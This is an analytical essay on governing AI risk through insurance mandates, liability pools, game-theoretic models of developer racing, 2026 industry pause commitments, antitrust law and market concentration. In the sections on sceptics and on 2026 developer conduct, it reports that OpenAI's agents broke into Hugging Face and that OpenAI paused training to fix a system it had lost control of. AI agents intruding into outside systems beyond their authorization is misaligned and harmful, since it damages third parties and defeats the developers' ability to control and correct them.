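A legislature could require AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer that covered a $5 trillion loss would have to charge about $5 billion more for every 0.1 percentage point of risk, so a developer would save that much each time it cut its risk by 0.1 points. This works only if the insurer can tell how risky each developer is. If it charges them all the same, insurance gives them less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

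Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. For this to happen, companies must already be taking too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, are racing for market share or are overconfident. Insurers must then correct this by setting a separate price for each company, monitoring what it does, and refusing cover to companies that won't follow safety standards. Some insurers have done this well and even paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements superficially and hide information.

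Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can put pressure on a developer by no longer buying a product that hurts them, but a bystander like Hugging Face can't. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A single insurer has no rival to undercut, so it is less tempted to charge too little. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the same money would still be at risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could profit from such a law, though the company did not fund the research.

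No insurer has $5 trillion, however, and none would stake all its capital on one event. If the law instead required $50 billion of cover, a developer worth $800 billion would already have far more than that at stake, so the insurance would add little to its financial incentive to avoid a catastrophe. The main benefit would be that outsiders with money at risk would inspect the developer's work and correct managers who are too optimistic.

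The same requirement would have a much larger effect on a start-up worth $20 million, which otherwise has almost nothing to lose. Before it could operate, it would have to persuade a solvent insurer that it was safe, so in practice the insurer would be issuing licences. A liberal may trust an insurer more than an official, because the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous system and loses business if it rejects a safe one. That argument is weaker for a mutual owned by the largest developers, since they might gain from turning a new competitor away.

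### Sharing the bill

Sharing liability across an industry, as American nuclear power does, can raise more money than one company has. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant buys private insurance, which now covers about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a limit that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond this, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

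Suppose five AI developers, each worth $800 billion, agreed to cover one another's disasters with everything they had. Together they could pay $4 trillion of Ball's $5 trillion. If the company at fault paid first, the other four would have $3.2 trillion at stake. They would gain up to $3.2 billion from cutting that company's risk of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so they would have good reason to inspect its laboratories and insist on improvements.

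In practice, no company would pledge everything it owns. The five are also competitors, so they would be reluctant to let one another in. And investors might sell shares in all AI companies after a catastrophe, so the pool would shrink just when victims needed it.

Even a well-funded pool needs a defendant and a working court. A start-up could release a model for anyone to download and then close down, or the developer could be in a country that ignores foreign judgments. After the worst disasters, there might be few survivors to bring a claim. Nozick allowed society to prohibit some risky acts even when the victims would receive full compensation, and the case for prohibition is stronger when nobody could compensate them. So a liberal who relies on liability for most harms can support a few rules to prevent such disasters without inconsistency, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives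 step-by-step help with biological weapons.

### If the risk is overstated

Ball reports that libertarians who fear state control of AI mostly deny that the catastrophic risks exist. A sceptic can fairly object that his $5 trillion figure is hypothetical. White House officials put the damage from NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack often described as the costliest in history, at about $10 billion, which a company worth $800 billion could pay in full. H would then be smaller than A, and ordinary liability would give the company the right incentive if the victims could prove their case. The Hugging Face break-in was also serious but far from catastrophic, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

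Past losses are weak evidence about the worst case, though, because the attackers in 2017 didn't have today's AI models. Defenders now have these models too, so nobody can be sure which side will gain more.

Other sceptics accept that a $5 trillion disaster is possible in theory but think it extremely unlikely. Suppose one of them believes there is only a one-in-twenty chance that AI could do so much damage. The safety measure that was worth $5 billion to society is then worth $250 million, and its value to the company falls from $0.8 billion to $40 million. Society should spend much less on precautions, but the market failure remains because the company still bears only 16 per cent of the loss. To argue that there is no market failure, the sceptic has to show that the damage would be small enough for the company to pay.

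One reader of Ball's essay argues that markets already discipline AI companies for harms short of catastrophe, because investors and insurers should offer better terms to laboratories with good safety records. If so, someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny might not object much to compulsory insurance. Cover for a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss should cost little more than $5 million a year, if anyone could supply it. But insurers often charge a lot for new risks they don't understand, so a high premium would not prove the sceptic wrong. Requiring developers to report near misses would give insurers better evidence for setting premiums without restricting what developers build.

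## Competition between developers and safety as a public good

Even a developer that would have to pay for every disaster it caused might do too little about safety. Its competitors can use the results of its safety research without sharing the cost. They can also overtake it if it spends longer on testing, and the public may end up relying on the systems of less careful companies. A government can ease the first problem by funding safety research, but the pressure to shorten testing is harder to remove.

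### Research that competitors can copy

Safety research is close to being a public good. Once a developer publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other developer can use it. Suppose the method would cost $30 million to develop and save each of five developers $10 million. Together they would save $50 million, but none of them would spend $30 million alone to save $10 million.

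Trout thinks laboratories underfund exploratory safety research for this reason. Such research has high initial costs, and its results are mostly ideas, which spread to competitors more easily than machines do. For example, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar filters.

Competition encourages some safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a developer that solved this problem would win business, but preventing a rare catastrophe attracts few customers. In a survey of machine-learning experts that Trout cites, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests they worried most about neglect of catastrophic risks. The survey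 measures opinion, so it cannot show how much laboratories ought to spend.

Most liberals can accept state funding for this research as a remedy, because classical liberals already let the state pay for a few public goods and a research grant doesn't restrict what anyone builds. Trout suggests that an insurer owned by the developers could also fund the research. It would pay the claims against all five companies in the example, so spending $30 million would save it $50 million. It would have less reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because these would not make its members' existing products safer.

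### Slowing down alone

Research funding doesn't stop developers from racing. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race ahead or slow down to make their models safer. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| Game 1 | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

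Now suppose a lead won by racing is worth less, perhaps because both developers fear losing control of a system built in a hurry.

| Game 2 | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by doing what B does. If the chance that B slows is p, A can expect 4p from slowing and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should slow if p is more than one half. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, although both would prefer to slow together. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

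In Game 2, an inspector who could confirm that both laboratories had slowed might solve the problem without any power to punish them. In Game 1, the inspector's report would make no difference by itself, because A prefers to race even when it knows B has slowed. To make A slow, the penalty for racing must be larger than 1, the amount A gains by racing whatever B does. With a penalty of 2, racing alone would give A 2, while slowing with B would give it 3. The inspector would still be useful for finding out who should be penalized.

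Assurance is harder with more developers. Suppose Game 2 has many players, and a developer benefits from slowing only if all the others slow too. If it is 90 per cent sure that each competitor will slow, independently of the others, it is 53 per cent sure that six competitors will all slow but only 48 per cent sure that seven will, so it races when it has seven competitors.

Repetition can help in Game 1. Suppose both developers slow down in each round until one of them races, after which both race in every round. A developer that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep slowing down if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. If its competitor takes two rounds to notice, the chance has to be more than about 58 per cent. But retaliation does not deter racing if the first company to build a very powerful system gains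 a lead that nobody can overcome.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single winner. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

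A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by an amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its own AI is now more dangerous by d. The gain and the loss balance when

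*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it takes more risks when the second team is close behind. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which e is 1 and μ is 2.

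| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions to both patterns. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others, so adding teams can lower the risk. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

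The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and no agreements. Its finding that information can be dangerous also applies only to knowledge of other teams' capabilities. In Game 2, developers gain from knowing that their competitors are being careful. The safest approach would therefore be for an inspector to tell each laboratory how cautious the others were but not how capable, although capabilities are hard to conceal when companies advertise their models' test scores.

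### What developers did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, which the publication Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This corresponds to the outcome in both games where a developer that slows down alone gets nothing.

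The policy replaces the old promise with conditional ones. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. A developer in Game 2 would make the second promise. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and it expects to often lack the information to tell.

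OpenAI slowed down unilaterally. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. This doesn't rule out Game 1, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop and fix a system it had lost control of. A company can pause for two weeks to do that and still be unwilling to fall behind its competitors.

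An open letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposes three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's.
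2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk endorsed the plan but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports both responses.

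This support is weak evidence that the developers are in Game 2. In both games, a company that intends to race gains if its competitor slows, so it too has a reason to praise restraint. Letting in evaluators is better evidence, because a company that intends to race has more to hide. Neither game accounts for differences in the companies' positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If every company slows equally, the leader stays in front, so the companies behind have less to gain from a slowdown.

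Competitors also have to trust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. An evaluator that the companies chose jointly and paid from a common fund would be more reassuring than one that depended on the company it inspected.

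Game 2 fits the record on inexpensive precautions fairly well. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. Game 1 is the safer assumption for a long slowdown, because no leading developer has accepted one without conditions.

### When racing is good for the public

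Developers' payoffs don't show whether a race between them makes the public better off. Two petrol stations on the same road can also be in Game 1. Both would earn more if both kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. The law is meant to keep them in this position because drivers benefit from the lower prices.

AI users likewise get better systems sooner when developers race. In Game 1, the two developers' combined payoff is 4 lower when they race than when they both slow down. If the public gains 5 from getting the technology earlier and faces no extra danger, the race is worth having. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts that holding back AI deprives people of benefits.

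Racing is a market failure only when the danger outweighs the benefits of speed. But developers in Game 1 would race whether or not it does, so their racing is no evidence that racing is safe.

### Private agreements and antitrust law

The simplest liberal remedy is a contract under which each developer deposits 2 with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it races. This would make slowing the better choice in Game 1. The state would only have to enforce an ordinary contract, which minimal regulation allows.

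In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between developers to slow AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts won't enforce an illegal contract. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research protects such a pact only in part.

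Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but only a small one to joint safety research, because sharing safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this statement as a model for AI, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

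Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The matter was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection.

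Kanter's answer works for companies that want to warn each other about a security flaw, but it offers little reassurance to companies that want to agree to delay their next models. The Justice Department can review a specific proposal in advance, and the companies would have a better chance with a common safety test than with a common release date. A test restricts competition less because each company can still release a model as soon as it passes.

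Some libertarians would abolish antitrust law altogether, which would make the contract enforceable. It would also let the same companies agree on prices.

### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that protected a shared resource without selling it or handing it to the state. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best sites. They made a list of fishing sites and drew lots for them each September. Every day until January each boat moved one site east, and after that one site west, so everyone had a turn at the best sites. Cheating was easy to detect because the fisher whose turn it was at a site would find someone else's boat there.

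Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions;
- a say in the rules for most of the people they bind;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences;
- cheap ways to settle disputes;
- a government that lets the users organise themselves;
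- in larger systems, small groups working within bigger ones.

AI developers could meet some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so it is fairly clear who would have to join, and the embedded evaluators could act as monitors. But American antitrust law may prevent developers from organising. Small penalties for first offences are also a poor fit because, while a fishery survives one stolen catch, a single reckless AI system could do permanent damage.

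The largest difference between Alanya's fishers and AI developers is that the fishers themselves suffered when their fishery was disorderly, so they had good reason to choose strict rules. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the industry, so a self-governing group of developers would probably choose less caution than those people want. It might also use its meetings to keep prices up. Self-government is more promising for sharing incident reports and running common tests than for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

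### A rule that binds every developer

John Stuart Mill thought that a law could sometimes help people do what they all wanted. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he supposes that factory workers could earn as much in a nine-hour day as in a ten-hour day if all of them worked nine hours. Each would still gain by working a tenth hour for extra pay while the others went home. If enough of them did so, everybody would end up working ten hours for what they could have earned in nine. Mill did not recommend a nine-hour law, but he accepted that these workers might need one to keep their day to nine hours.

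Developers in Game 1 are in the same position. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all leading American AI companies is the most effective way to slow the race, since regulation also binds companies that won't cooperate. The magazine objects that established companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than newcomers can. A rule that covered only the few developers of the most advanced models would partly meet this objection.

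The penalty has to be large if offenders are hard to catch. If a company gains $10 billion by racing and the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine must exceed $40 billion. If evaluators inside the laboratories raise the chance of detection to nine in ten, a fine of just over $11 billion is enough. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, as the newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* points out. Such a promise might help in Game 2 if companies could check that the others were keeping it, but not in Game 1.

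Mill's argument supports a rule only if the developers themselves would prefer it to racing. If they preferred to race and racing endangered everyone else, a liberal would have to justify the rule by the harm principle instead.

### Rivalry between states

A national rule can slow a country's own developers, but foreign developers may carry on. Governments can then face either game themselves, and no court has the authority to fine a government that races.

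Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will think it is in Game 1. Alberto also quotes China's Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global AI governance. If each government expects the other to race, both will race in Game 2 as well.

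Governments have sometimes limited a race without a higher authority to enforce the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on missiles in 1972, and each checked the other's compliance by satellite. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the engineers inside are testing a model carefully or using better software to get more out of the same chips. Amodei's third step would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers.

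A country with a long lead has some room to slow down alone. If its developers are a year ahead, they can spend six months on safety and still be in front, as long as their foreign competitors don't speed up or steal their work. A two-month lead leaves much less room. If a strict national rule slows developers by more than their lead, it delays the benefits of AI at home, and foreign developers may impose much of the risk anyway. Leaving AI to the market doesn't remove the foreign risk either. A government could instead copy Anthropic's conditional promises, applying modest rules at once and stricter ones when other countries adopt the same rules and let inspectors check compliance.

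## Market power and the ownership of AI

Competition tempts AI developers to cut corners on safety, but it also keeps their prices down, and much of the case for minimal regulation relies on it. Krier expects competition to drive out AI agents that serve their users badly, and libertarians who worry about domination recommend a choice of suppliers, but neither safeguard works if one company owns the only AI worth using.

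### How many developers a market can support

Training an advanced model is very expensive, and the cost is the same however many customers the developer has. Suppose training costs $10 billion a year, serving a customer costs $50 a year, and each of 100 million customers will pay up to $300 a year. A single developer that serves everybody spends $150 per customer. If two developers split the market equally, each spreads the same training cost over half as many customers, so the cost per customer rises to $250. With three developers it rises to $350, which is more than any customer will pay, so one has to leave the market.

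| Developers sharing the market equally | $10bn training, 100m customers | $20bn training, 100m customers | $20bn training, 400m customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $250 | $100 |
| 2 | $250 | $450 | $150 |
| 3 | $350 | $650 | $200 |
| 5 | $550 | $1,050 | $300 |

Rising training costs reduce the number of competitors only when costs grow faster than demand. For example, in a market where doubling training costs would leave room for only one developer, there would be room for five if the number of customers also quadrupled.

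Competitors also need to offer different products. If two models were identical, each developer could win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price would fall to $50 and neither would recover its training costs. Investors who expected this would not fund a second model.

### Leads that feed on themselves

A developer with more users sees more of its model's mistakes, because people correct bad answers or abandon them. It can use this information to improve the model and attract more users. Business customers often forbid developers to train on their data, which limits the advantage.

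AI that speeds up AI research could matter more. Suppose one developer is four months ahead, and its newest model makes its research 50 per cent faster. A competitor gets the same boost only when it builds an equally good model, four months later. In those four months the leader does what would have taken six months at the old pace, while the competitor does four months' worth, so the gap grows from four months of work to six. The competitor, now also working faster, can do those six months of work in four, so it is still four months behind, but its product is further behind than before. If each new model speeds up research again, the gap in quality keeps growing while the lag in months stays the same.

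If the leader instead sells access to its new model immediately, the competitor can use it for research too, and the gap stays at four months of work.

### Copying and switching

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run these open-weight models, so many companies can sell the same one at close to the cost of running it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Tokens from cheap models earn much less than tokens from expensive ones, so this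 comparison overstates how much business OpenAI has lost.

Developers can also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, American companies can slow them down by guarding their own models better. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers do depend heavily on it, though several of the Chinese laboratories dispute this. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also rejects distillation as the main explanation for that model's progress.

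Customers can exploit this competition only if they can switch providers. A company whose software uses one model can often move to another with a small change to the code. Someone whose AI assistant has managed their calendar and letters for five years would find it harder to switch.

### How quickly competitors catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken the lead by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none had held it for 100 days. But a company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Some models also lost the lead by a difference within the margin of error.

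The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how soon customers can get a similar product from someone other than the leaders. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for.

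*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Much of the pressure on prices therefore comes from China, and it may weaken. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months as American chip controls and defences against distillation tighten. The controls may be justified on security grounds, but they also protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors.

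Prices for a fixed level of AI ability have fallen very quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input for GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which users of a public comparison site preferred to the original GPT-4. Epoch AI says the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, which makes it hard for a company to keep a market advantage without improving its models.

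A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall, so a falling price does not prove that there is competition. But a monopolist usually keeps part of the saving. If the most that each customer will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the cost of serving each one falls from $20 to $2, a monopolist maximizes its profit by cutting its price from $60 to $51. Competition would push the price from $20 to $2. A 200-fold fall in price is therefore hard to explain without competition, although an old ability also loses value once customers can buy a better one. Even when last year's model is cheap, it is little help to a law firm whose opponents can afford this year's.

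### Chips and data centres

Prices can be high despite competition between AI models if the models all depend on the same scarce equipment. Suppose ten companies offer equally good models, and each answer is worth $1 to a customer and requires computing that costs 10 cents to supply. If one company owned all the data centres, it could charge the model companies nearly $1 per answer, and customers would pay a monopoly price even though they had ten models to choose from.

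A few companies own a great many data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most of the money goes on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

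Spending on this scale keeps most newcomers out. SpaceX has joined the competition, but Finance.ua reports that it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 alone. But the four largest spenders are competing with one another and are not yet earning what a secure monopolist would. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later they were $45.2 billion short.

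Shortages can also give sellers power over prices, even without a monopoly. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). New data centres should ease that kind of shortage.

Chips are a tighter bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Copying a chip factory takes longer than the weeks in which a developer can copy a competitor's idea. According to Tom's Hardware, a chip that Huawei is about to release can do 2 quadrillion operations a second in one low-precision format, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task.

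### Standard Oil and U.S. Steel

Goldstein and Salib expect early advantages to erode. They use industrial history to answer the fear that whoever first claims the resources of space will keep them for ever. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib explain that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and that hoarding something scarce encourages others to invent substitutes. If markets fail to disperse power, democracies can break up the largest firms.

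Standard Oil is weak evidence for leaving markets alone. It refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880. By 1911 its share had fallen to about two-thirds, partly because discoveries in Texas and elsewhere had helped new competitors, but it still dominated the industry when the Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies that year.

The history of U.S. Steel supports the hands-off view better. The company made about two-thirds of American steel when J. P. Morgan formed it in 1901, partly from Carnegie's company. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break it up, but its share still fell to about a third over the following decades. This was partly because it kept its prices high, which let smaller competitors charge a little less and grow, but also meant that its customers overpaid for many years.

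Both of Goldstein and Salib's mechanisms could work differently for AI. Rockefeller sold kerosene for lamps, and he couldn't stop Thomas Edison from inventing a better light. But if AI does most of the inventing, a company that owns the best AI may also invent the best substitutes for its own products. Trade could also increase concentration. When the leading developer can earn more from each chip than its rivals can, it will outbid them for chips in an efficient market.

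### Signs that competition is failing

The clearest warning would be a self-reinforcing lead. Measuring the lead in months might not reveal this, since competitors can stay four months behind while their products get steadily worse by comparison. Epoch AI also measures the gap in index points. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that gap widened year after year while the leader's AI did more and more of the leader's research, Goldstein and Salib's historical cases would be little reassurance.

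A second danger is that a company stops selling its best model and uses it to compete with its former customers. Suppose a developer can earn $1 billion a month by selling access, or it can keep the model and spend two years building its own drug and software businesses, which would then earn $3 billion a month until competitors caught up. Keeping the model pays more only if the lead lasts longer than three years. Leads are now shorter than that, so the developer should sell. But if AI helped it build those businesses in six months, any lead longer than nine months would be enough.

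Public rankings cannot show whether an AI company is keeping its best models for its own use, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Withholding a dangerous model can be responsible, so a better sign of trouble is when a company withholds a model from its customers and then uses it to enter their industries. A safety rule that restricts selling a model but not using it inside the company could make this more likely.

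### Breaking up a dominant AI company

Antitrust is general law, so a liberal can support using it against an AI company without giving up minimal regulation. But American courts have applied it slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled on the remedy in September 2025. Partly because new AI products had begun to compete with Google, he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, though he ordered it to share some search data with competitors. This suggests that new competition can sometimes check a monopoly sooner than courts do, but that helps little if the AI market itself needs correcting.

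Antitrust law also might not stop a developer from taking an unbeatable lead through its own research and then keeping its model to itself. The law punishes companies that gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but it does not usually punish a company that wins by having a better product, and it seldom forces a company to sell to its competitors. Congress would have to write a new rule to cover such a case, possibly against the wishes of the richest company in the country.

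Splitting a developer into several smaller ones could also be wasteful. In the market with room for two, a court that created three would leave each with costs of $350 per customer and add another competitor to the safety race. A court could instead separate data centres from model development, so that the owner of the computers had no model of its own to favour. Or it could order a dominant developer to license its technology, as the telephone company AT&T had to do with its existing patents in 1956. Licensing suits AI because a copied model works as well as the original, although each copy also gives criminals another opportunity to steal the model.

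None of these remedies would necessarily spread ownership. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, each shareholder received shares in all the new companies. The shares rose in value, and Rockefeller became richer. Splitting a dominant AI company in the same way might lower prices for its customers, but the same people would own the new companies.

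## Wages and income when AI does the work more cheaply

Who owns AI will matter far more if AI takes away the wages that most people live on. In standard economics, losing a job to a cheaper competitor is not a market failure, so the loss of those wages is not the clear case for intervention that a liberal who wants the state to correct market failures might expect.

Suppose an accountant charges $30 for an hour's work, an AI service starts doing the same work for $5, and she finds another job that pays $15 an hour. For each hour, her customers save $25 and she loses $15, so together they are $10 better off. Her loss is a pecuniary externality, because it reaches her only through prices. Banning the AI service would cost her customers $25 for every $15 it saved her. They could instead pay her $15 and keep $10. They have no duty to do so, and the result is efficient even if they don't, but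 she may end up much poorer.

### A risk that nobody insures

That conclusion assumes complete markets, including insurance against every risk people care about. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, point out that nobody insures people's earning ability. An insurer that promised to replace lost salaries would attract customers who already expected to lose their jobs, and would give them less reason to look for new ones.

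In a hypothetical country, everyone earns $60,000. AI will raise half the workers' incomes to $100,000 and cut the other half's to $25,000, and nobody knows in advance which half they will be in. Average income rises to $62,500, and insurance could guarantee everyone that amount. If there is no insurance and wellbeing rises with the square root of income, the gamble is worth only as much to each person as a certain $56,250, so everyone would rather keep the old technology at $60,000. Companies will still adopt AI because it lowers their costs and they don't bear the risk it adds to other people's incomes.

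Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, prove a general version of this result. A price change moves money between buyers and sellers, and with complete markets the gains and losses cancel out. When insurance is missing, a price change can also make people's incomes more or less risky, and nobody takes this into account when deciding what to buy or produce. Greenwald and Stiglitz find that there is almost always some tax or subsidy that would make everyone better off. They do not address how a real government would come to choose it.

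It's also hard to know which tax to choose. Lee and Zeckhauser construct one economy where people are too cautious and another where they take too many risks. In the first, everyone's expected wellbeing would rise by only about 0.1 per cent if they all chose better. So missing insurance is a reason to look for a remedy, but it does not show that a tax to slow AI would help. Lee and Zeckhauser say the best solution would be to create the missing insurance. A government can come close by taxing the winners and paying the losers. In the example, moving $37,500 from each winner to each loser gives everyone $62,500, and the country keeps the technology.

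Lee and Zeckhauser also find that this inefficiency disappears when everyone faces the same prospects. If AI made all work less valuable at once, workers could not insure one another, because nobody would have wages to spare. But the owners of chips, land and shares would gain as workers lost, so any insurance would have to come from them.

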